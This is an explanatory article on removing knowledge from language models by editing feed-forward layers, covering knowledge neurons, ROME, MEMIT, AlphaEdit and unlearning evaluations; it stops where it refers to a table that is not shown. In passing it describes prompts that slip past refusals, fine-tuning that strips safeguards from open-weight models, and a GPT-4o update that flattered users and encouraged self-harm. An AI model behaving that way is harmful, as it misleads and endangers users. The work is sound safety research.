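# Can editing feed-forward memories reliably remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour from language models?

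## What feed-forward layers are, and what removing knowledge would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. Whatever the model learns is stored in those weights, whether it is the capital of France, a private person's phone number or the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. Knowledge editing means changing a few of the weights to change what the model outputs about one chosen fact and nothing else. Unlearning is a broader term for any procedure meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain material, usually by training it further.

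Many editing methods change a network's feed-forward layers (also called MLPs, for multilayer perceptrons). These layers hold most of the weights, and their arithmetic resembles that of a memory with separate entries. This resemblance suggests a simple way to remove an unwanted fact, by finding its entry and blanking it.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are probably five. A table called the embedding matrix supplies a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. From then on, each position in the prompt carries a running vector of that length, called the residual stream. Every later component takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language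 Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole network in terms of the residual stream.

The components are arranged in a stack of blocks, each containing an attention part followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention part has several heads, which move information between positions. At the position of "is", each head computes a weight for every position up to that one, combines the vectors there in proportion to the weights, passes them through a matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is". This lets information about "France" reach the position where the model predicts the next word. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately.

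After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If training went well, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

Inside a feed-forward layer, a first matrix multiplies the incoming vector x, a simple non-linear function f acts on each of the resulting numbers, and a second matrix turns them back into a vector of the original length. Neuron by neuron, and leaving out constant terms, the calculation is:

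MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) vᵢ, where aᵢ(x) = f(kᵢ · x)

Each i stands for one neuron. Its key vector kᵢ comes from the first matrix, and the product kᵢ · x is large when x points in a similar direction to the key. The activation aᵢ(x) is a single number that measures how strongly the neuron fires on this input. The value vector vᵢ comes from the second matrix and is the same for every input. The neuron multiplies vᵢ by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

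In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compare feed-forward layers to an earlier device, the neural memory, which compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted mix of the matching values. A feed-forward layer does almost the same, except that the weights in the mix need not sum to one. They give the example of a key that responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", with a value that favours the word "while". In the standard transformer design, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters. The 16-layer model they studied had 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them.

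Many current models use gated layers, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Each neuron in a gated layer has two reading vectors instead of one key, and its activation is the product of their responses to the input. The layer's output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. But *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that the activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron adds its value vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others.

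Setting one activation to zero deletes exactly aᵢ(x)vᵢ from the layer's output, and replacing a value vector changes what the neuron contributes without changing when it fires. But either change applies to every text on which the neuron fires, whether or not the text concerns France, and the effects spread beyond the layer because later blocks take the altered stream as input. Any layer built from two matrices with a non-linearity between them can be written as this sum, whatever it has learned, so whether its value vectors carry facts has to be tested by experiment.

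### Why developers want removal

Developers usually keep a model from giving out harmful information by training it to refuse and by putting filters around it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) argue in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* that this is inadequate, because a model that is able to describe how to make a bioweapon may still do so if a cleverly written prompt gets past the refusal.

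The worry is greatest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, users can switch off any external filter, fine-tune the model (train it further on a modest set of examples) until its safeguards fail, and keep their copies whatever the developer does later. When OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than three million times a month. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken safeguards too. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the weights would put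 the developer in a much better position, because an attacker would have to supply that knowledge from elsewhere.

Researchers usually measure the removal of hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Much of this knowledge also has good uses. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may reconstruct a deleted capability from the harmless knowledge it has kept.

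Removing private data from a model is partly a legal question. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models, although *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this reading is disputed. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over privacy concerns about language models, but a court later overturned the decision, according to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

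Harmful habits are a looser category. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that pads its answers because the preference data used in training favoured longer ones. Such a habit has no single question and answer to look for. Barez and colleagues doubt that deleting knowledge can reliably correct a model's values, which they regard as a product of everything it has learned. They consider removing identifiable personal data the most viable use of unlearning.

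### Removal and suppression

Suppose a model correctly gives 1948 as the year the World Health Organization began, and its developer wants to remove that fact. Further training might only suppress it, so that the model replies "I don't know" but the year stays in the weights, and a different prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring it out again. Removing the fact would mean that the weights no longer contain it.

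Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the same organisation as an example to make the distinction exact. They compare the real world with an imagined one in which the correct year was 1949 and the training and unlearning were the same. If the unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be zero, where Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Someone with the edited weights could then do no better than chance at telling 1948 from 1949. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess, because general knowledge always narrows the options a little.

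*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) places a middle grade between the two extremes, in which the knowledge inside the model is weaker but an attacker can still recover part of it.

An edit that replaces an old answer with a new one may erase the old answer or only hide it. Xu and colleagues accept such an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for what remains of the original association. Bogen and colleagues are stricter, reserving "removal" for leaving data out of training or for methods proven to produce nearly the same result. They class model editing with output filters as a form of suppression, so an ordinary edit cannot count as removal, however well it performs. Deeb and Roger's definition is more useful for judging edits, because whether an edit meets it can be measured.

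### How researchers test a deletion

Nobody can directly compute mutual information over billions of weights, so researchers use other tests to look for the fact. Five kinds recur in the literature.

- The target answer is gone. The simplest check is to ask the question. Patil and colleagues make it harder by allowing the attacker B guesses, and they count the deletion as a failure if the answer appears anywhere among the B candidates. An attacker may be able to try several passwords, or to harass someone at every one of several possible email addresses. A person who asked for the deletion of a work address would hardly be content to find it on a list of 20.

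- Other knowledge stays. A model with all its knowledge wiped would pass the check above. Researchers therefore measure locality, how far an edit leaves everything else unchanged. Patil and colleagues compare accuracy before and after the edit on random facts and on neighbouring ones, which share the relation and the answer of the target. If the target is the location of the Louvre, the location of the Eiffel Tower is a neighbour.

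- The deletion holds under rephrasing and implication. This is the generalisation of the edit, and it covers other wordings, languages and formats as well as consequences of the fact. If a model no longer names the capital of France but still answers "the Seine" when someone asks which river runs through the French capital, the link may well have survived.

- Nothing is readable inside the model. A tester can apply the unembedding matrix early, to the residual stream after a middle block, and see which tokens score highest there. This technique is the logit lens. If "Paris" ranks high halfway up the stack and disappears only near the end, the edit has hidden the answer late in the computation. A clean result proves less. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations can fail to find knowledge that a clever prompt still extracts.

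- Little returns after fine-tuning. Earlier relearning tests counted how many training steps or examples a model needed to regain the lost material, but there was no baseline for how quick a recovery is suspicious, and training on the deleted facts may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger get round this by choosing facts that give no clue to one another. They apply unlearning to all of them, fine-tune the model on one part and question it on the rest. In their experiments the attacker trains on 628 questions and the test uses another 157. Whatever comes back on those 157 must have been in the weights all along. A failure to recover anything is weaker evidence, because a better attack might have succeeded.

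An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Xu and colleagues propose that evaluators declare in advance which attacks they will use and when they will test, and claim removal only if the edit succeeds on every route to the information that the request covers, under every declared attack and at every declared time. Under this proposal, the claim is unsupported if any of these tests is missing, even if the edit passed all the others.

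### The retrained model as a standard

Ideally, an unlearned model is compared with one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. Researchers call that material the forget set, and the material whose knowledge must survive the retain set. Let D be the full training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution as A(D \ F), the result of training on everything except F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different weights. Xu and colleagues emphasise that matching the retrained model's answers on a finite list of prompts does not meet this requirement. Shankar and colleagues set out a relaxed version that allows a bounded difference between the distributions. For any set τ of possible models, the probability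 that unlearning produces a member of τ may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ.

The score of a model retrained without the unwanted text would give the edited model a target. Blind guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%, but a model that had never seen text about weapons might score higher by using general biology. If the edited model scored well below the retrained one, that would suggest the edit had damaged the model or hidden the knowledge, although the low score alone could easily be mistaken for success.

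The obvious obstacle to retraining is the computation, since each deletion means training a large model again from the start. Choosing which data to leave out is at least as hard. Nobody could list every document that states or implies that Paris is the capital of France. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) argues that a forget set often covers only part of the knowledge people want removed, because similar information is scattered through the rest of the training data. Bogen and colleagues ask what it would take to retrain an image model without Spiderman. Leaving out the copyrighted pictures would still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while leaving out spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far too much. Retraining also does not guarantee safe output, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can produce a particular number it has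 never seen.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing the missing reference for a hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. They released the models and suggest using them to test unlearning algorithms. The filtered models have a known bias as a reference because the filter erred on the side of removing too much, so they also missed harmless biology that a precise deletion ought to spare.

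## Evidence that feed-forward layers store facts

Blanking a value vector can delete a fact only if the model relies on that vector to recall it. Researchers have looked for evidence of this reliance by checking whether the keys and values of trained models match anything recognisable, and by switching neurons off to see which answers change.

### Reading the keys and values

Geva and colleagues began by picking 160 keys at random, 10 from each layer of their 16-layer model, which was trained on Wikipedia articles. They then ran every prefix of every training sentence through the model. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each key, they kept the 25 prefixes on which the neuron fired most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

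The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, meaning the prefixes shared a word or phrase. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards the prefixes more often shared a topic but little wording. One key in the top layer responded to text about television shows. Deleting the last token of a prefix also changed the activation less in the upper layers, which is consistent with this shift from wording to topic.

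Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into next-token probabilities, as if it were the final state of the residual stream. They then compared its top token with the token that actually followed the prefix that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched, perhaps because the lower layers use different coordinates from the output. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. Some values matched much more closely. For example, one value's top token was "part", which was the next word for 92% of the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated its key, such as one ending "owing in large".

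This is good evidence that some upper-layer neurons link a pattern in the text to a likely next word. It is weaker evidence that they store facts, because knowing that "part" follows "in large" is knowledge of English rather than of the world. Single neurons also seldom determined a layer's prediction on their own. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any one of its values.

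Recognisable patterns can also mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to human emotions. To show that a neuron matters for a fact, researchers have to change the neuron and see whether the model's answer changes.

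### Switching off knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied how BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in a text, stores facts. They used a version with 12 layers, each with 3,072 feed-forward neurons. Their data contained 27,738 facts across 34 relations. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into several prompts with the answer left blank.

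For each prompt they gave every neuron an attribution score. Let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is set to a, and let ā be its normal activation on that prompt. The score is

Attr = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

They raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the answer's probability. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability if that neuron alone were turned off. For each prompt, they kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. Some of these might respond to the prompt's wording rather than the fact, so they then kept only those that recurred across most prompts for the same fact.

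Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average for each relation lay between two and five. The small overlap between the sets is more telling. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

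Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen only for their high activations lowered it by 1.5%. Some drop was expected, since the attribution score selects for this effect. But the neurons also responded to new text from the web. The neurons for Ireland's capital fired strongly on a sentence calling Dublin the country's capital and largest city, and weakly on one calling it Ireland's most iconic destination.

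A 29% drop falls far short of deletion. If the model had given "Dublin" a probability of 90%, the drop would leave it at about 64%, and "Dublin" would still be the top answer.

Dai and colleagues also edited the weights. To replace an answer, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of the knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction for 34.4% of facts. To erase a whole relation, they zeroed the value vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across the relation's facts. They measured the effect in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

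| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The figures support a more modest conclusion than that of Dai and colleagues, who call this a promising way to erase knowledge. BERT's perplexities for birthplaces and occupations were in the thousands before the edits, so it hardly knew those facts to begin with. Erasure had the least effect on citizenship, the relation BERT knew best. Erasing work locations had a larger effect, but it also did the most damage to other relations.

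### Knowledge or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that these neurons hold no knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron for singular words ("this", "that") and another for plural ones ("these", "those"). The scores and layers looked just like those for facts.

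Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including some that weren't used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but is more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. These edits reversed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

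Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, an editing method that rewrites one feed-forward matrix and succeeds far more often on the prompt it targets. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They say the layers store "token expression patterns".

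The same layers could store both grammar and facts, so finding grammar in them does not show that facts are absent. Separate storage could also explain the failures with Ottawa and tooth pain. A model might store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa, capital of, Canada", with further entries for other wordings, and the edit might have changed only one of them. Whether such a collection counts as "knowledge" is partly a question of terms. But Niu and colleagues have identified the real difficulty for someone trying to delete the fact, who would have to remove every entry.

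### Neurons that fire on unrelated inputs

An older objection is that many neurons have no single meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds only to French text with one that fires on six unrelated phrases. Researchers call the second kind polysemantic. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Neel Nanda points out in a glossary entry, quoted in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, that superposition implies polysemantic neurons but that neurons can be polysemantic without it.

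If superposition were the rule, deleting the neurons behind one fact would also damage unrelated facts, and nobody could predict which ones. Many researchers therefore stopped analysing individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as sums of a few interpretable features.

Later comparisons found a smaller difference between neurons and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated each neuron's activation as a feature and scored neurons and SAEs on the same benchmark. One test trains simple classifiers to detect properties such as sentiment from a few features. On Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons scored 0.876 and the SAE 0.879. However, a Llama model with random weights scored 0.837, so a large part of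 each score may have little to do with what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues also report that both approaches did worse on tests that change a feature and check the effect, and editing depends on making such changes successfully.

The strongest claims for neurons came in late 2026 from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks a neuron's apparently unrelated triggers usually develop from one another during training. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages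 depend on how many weak activations one counts.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

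In reply, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's model needed 12% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

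Neither set of measurements provides much evidence about rare facts. Prediction error is an average over ordinary text, which rarely includes questions about an obscure toxin. The weak activations could matter a great deal for answering such a question but barely affect the average.

### How many neurons one fact needs

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic fellowship project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. They interpreted these additions with the J-lens, which averages Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) over many positions in text to estimate how a change at a middle layer affects the words the model is likely to produce. The results are approximate, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. They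 also describe an improved version.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used such interpretations of neurons to examine models after unlearning.

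Individual facts were much more spread out. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 15 of the 18 facts they tested required changing between 44 and 273 neurons.

This need not contradict the four neurons per fact that Dai and colleagues found. They looked for the few neurons with the largest effect, and switching those off left most of the answer's probability in place. Making the answer wrong is a harder test, and their model, BERT, is much smaller. There is a similar gap for grammar. Niu and colleagues shifted probabilities with one neuron but reversed few of the model's choices, whereas Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that controlling subject-verb agreement took about 100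 neurons.

According to Shone and Dunlap, the neurons behind a fact are at least related to it, so a developer could hope to find them by examining what they contribute. But a neuron related to one fact is likely to be used for similar facts too. The method in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) groups neurons that fire together, and the same combinations appeared in features with related meanings. Press coverage of the Anthropic work gives an example of altering part of such a network. When the neurons for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* were altered, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. The model had apparently kept the surrounding clues and given an answer that fitted them.

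### The "John" neuron

A readable neuron may still be unsafe to delete. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce "John" in answer to two very different questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

The neuron has a value vector v and an activation a, and the unembedding matrix uses a vector u to score "John". If we ignore the layers above, the neuron adds a(v · u) to that score. The value vector points away from u, so v · u is negative. The activation is also negative on both questions, so the product is positive and the neuron raises the score both times. Replacing v with zeros would remove this support from both answers.

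Suppose a developer wants the model to forget password-cracking tools. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention "John", so a search through such descriptions could easily miss it. A search by output would find the neuron and label it accurately. By Shone and Dunlap's count, it is also clean, because it adds the same concept in both cases. The label "John" does not show that a question about the Bible depends on the neuron.

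Deleting this neuron alone might not change either answer, since other neurons contribute to both. The risk grows when an edit removes a hundred neurons, each of which may support a different set of harmless facts. The developer could instead alter the weights that make the neuron fire, so that it stays off for password tools but still fires for the Gospel. This would work only to the extent that those weights can distinguish the two subjects in the residual stream. The developer would also need to know about the Gospel question, which means running the model on a wide range of harmless text to see where else the neuron is active.

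## How a stored fact is overwritten or blanked

Two questions that activate the same neuron, like those about the password tool and the Gospel, still activate different combinations of the layer's thousands of neurons, so an edit can target a combination instead of a single neuron. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Niu and colleagues used to make a model name Rome as the capital of Canada. The later methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend ROME to many facts. All three replace an old answer with a new one, so a developer who wants to delete a fact has to decide what to write in its place.

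### Overwriting one fact with ROME

ROME changes the second matrix, W, of one feed-forward layer. The columns of W are the neurons' value vectors, so if k is the list of all the neurons' activations at one token, the layer's output Wk is the sum Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. In the rest of this section, "key" means such a list of activations rather than the key vector of one neuron.

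Suppose the edit is meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. ROME does this in three steps.

1. Compute the subject's key, k*. The model processes several short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", each with a different random beginning. ROME averages the layer's activations at the last token of the name, so that the key depends less on the words before it.

2. Find the new value, v*. This is an output that, if the layer produced it at that token, would make the model say the tower is in Rome. Gradient descent adjusts this one vector for up to 20 steps while the weights stay fixed. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.

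3. Change the matrix so that k* retrieves v*:

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The terms have the following roles.

- v* − Wk* is the gap between the output the edit requires and the output the layer gives now. Call it r.
- C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean). It records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys, taken from tokens in Wikipedia articles.
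- C⁻¹k* is the subject's key after reweighting. Directions that ordinary text uses heavily count for less, and distinctive ones count for more.
- The denominator is a single number. It scales the change so that W'k* = Wk* + r, which is exactly v*.

Of the many matrices that would send k* to v*, this one gives the smallest total squared error on the other stored values. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and those of V their values, so that C = KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best least-squares fit, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. They then minimise ‖W'K − V‖² under the condition W'k* = v*. With a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the condition, the solution satisfies W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting WKKᵀ = VKᵀ leaves (W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ and choosing Λ to meet the condition gives the formula above.

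Treating a feed-forward layer as a least-squares memory is an idealisation, since nobody trains it to be one. The formula is still justified without this assumption because, of all the changes that send k* to v*, it moves the layer's outputs on the existing keys by the smallest total squared distance.

The change is a column vector times a row vector, hence the "rank one" in the method's name. Every neuron's value vector shifts along the same direction r, by an amount that depends on that neuron's entry in the row. ROME therefore alters value vectors across the whole layer, whereas Dai and colleagues altered only a few.

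An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model did more than repeat the new answer, also writing that the tower stood across from St. Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues edit layer 18 of the model's 48, but Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) caution in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that the layer these methods edit need not be the one where the model stores the fact.

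The key identifies a subject rather than a fact. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the model processes "Tower" before "located", so the key at "Tower" is the same whether the prompt is about the tower's location, height or designer. This key now retrieves the new value v*, so v* must supply the new location along with everything else the layer used to contribute about the tower. The penalty in step 2 protects only part of that other information. When Meng and colleagues changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. Setting v* to zero would be cruder still, because it would blank everything this layer contributes about the subject.

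### What happens to other keys

A two-neuron example shows how the side effects arise. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged and ordinary text uses both directions equally. Suppose also that the subject's key is k* = (0.8, 0.6) and the edit blanks the stored fact by setting v* = (0, 0).

The gap r is (−0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. Because C is the identity, C⁻¹k* is k*, and the denominator is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The formula gives a new matrix with rows (0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.64). Multiplying it by k* gives (0, 0), as intended.

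The key (1, 0) used to return itself and now returns (0.36, −0.48), so its output has moved by 0.8. The output for (0, 1) has moved by 0.6. The key (−0.6, 0.8) is at a right angle to k*, and its output has not moved.

In general, the output for any key k moves by αr, where

α = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The number α measures how much the two keys overlap after C reweights the directions. It doesn't depend on what the keys mean, so if a harmless fact has a key that overlaps with the target's, the edit changes that fact's output too.

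The matrix C affects which directions an edit damages most. Suppose the first direction were more common in ordinary text, so that C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same edit would then move (1, 0) by 0.38 and (0, 1) by 1.15. Concentrating the damage on the less common direction lowers the total when each direction is weighted by how much ordinary text uses it. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia, so knowledge is least protected if its keys point in directions that are rare there. This might include specialised but harmless biology when a developer deletes something about a pathogen.

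Overlap also lets an edit affect other versions of the same fact. Verma and colleagues measured α between English prompts and their translations in Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. An English edit would therefore make at most about 40% of its intended change on the German key, and hardly any on the Hindi one. A developer would like a large overlap with every version of the unwanted fact and none with anything else, but the model's existing keys determine how large these overlaps are.

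*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, under superposition, edits cannot be both perfectly local and perfectly general once the number of stored items exceeds a certain capacity. The evidence that most neurons have one main function does not remove the problem, because two related facts can still activate many of the same neurons.

### Many facts at once with MEMIT

ROME edits a single fact, and repeating it thousands of times damages the model. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles a large batch together. The subjects' keys form the columns of a matrix K₁, and the gaps between the wanted and present outputs form the columns of R. Instead of forcing every new value to be exact, MEMIT minimises the squared errors on old and new associations together. The solution is

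Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W. The matrix C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a number λ, which sets how heavily the old associations weigh against the new ones. A typical value of λ is 15,000. In ROME the scale of C cancels out, but here it matters.

For a single edit, the formula moves the output for k* by s/(1 + s) of the intended distance, where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. In the two-neuron example with C₀ equal to the identity, s is 1, so the target's output moves only halfway to zero, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.3), and the side effects also halve. Reducing λ to a tenth would move the output 91% of the way but bring back most of the side effects.

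MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to leave the model more stable. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues edit layers 3 to 8. They first find the state that the residual stream should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. The edit to layer 3 closes one-sixth of the gap between the current state and this target, the edit to layer 4 closes one-fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. Each edit alters the keys in the layers above, so MEMIT recomputes them before the next edit.

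Calculating edits as a batch works much better than making them one at a time. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J with 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. The model gave the requested answer for 96.7% of them after a MEMIT batch edit, and for 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

### Protecting keys with AlphaEdit

ROME and MEMIT both trade some damage to old knowledge for success on the new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule out the damage by restricting the directions in which an edit can act. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. A large eigenvalue marks a direction that the protected keys use. Fang and colleagues discard those directions and build a projection matrix P from the rest. If PK₀ = 0, then any change of the form ΔP satisfies

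(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output on every protected key is the same as before. They then look for the change of this form that best fits the new values. Two penalties keep the change small and limit its effect on K_p, the keys from earlier rounds of editing. The result is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

In the two-neuron example, suppose (1, 0) is a protected key. The projection keeps only the second direction, so the edit can act only on the second entry of a key. The target k* has only 0.6 in that entry, so blanking it exactly requires scaling the change up by 1/0.6. The new matrix has rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 0). It still maps k* to zero and preserves the output for (1, 0), but the output for (0, 1) now changes by 1.67 instead of 0.6. The output for (−0.6, 0.8), which the original edit did not affect, changes by 1.33.

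AlphaEdit's own formula avoids such a large movement because it penalises the size of the change. This penalty also weakens the edit, as the last column of the table shows. The MEMIT and AlphaEdit columns use C₀ = I and a single edit, with no earlier ones.

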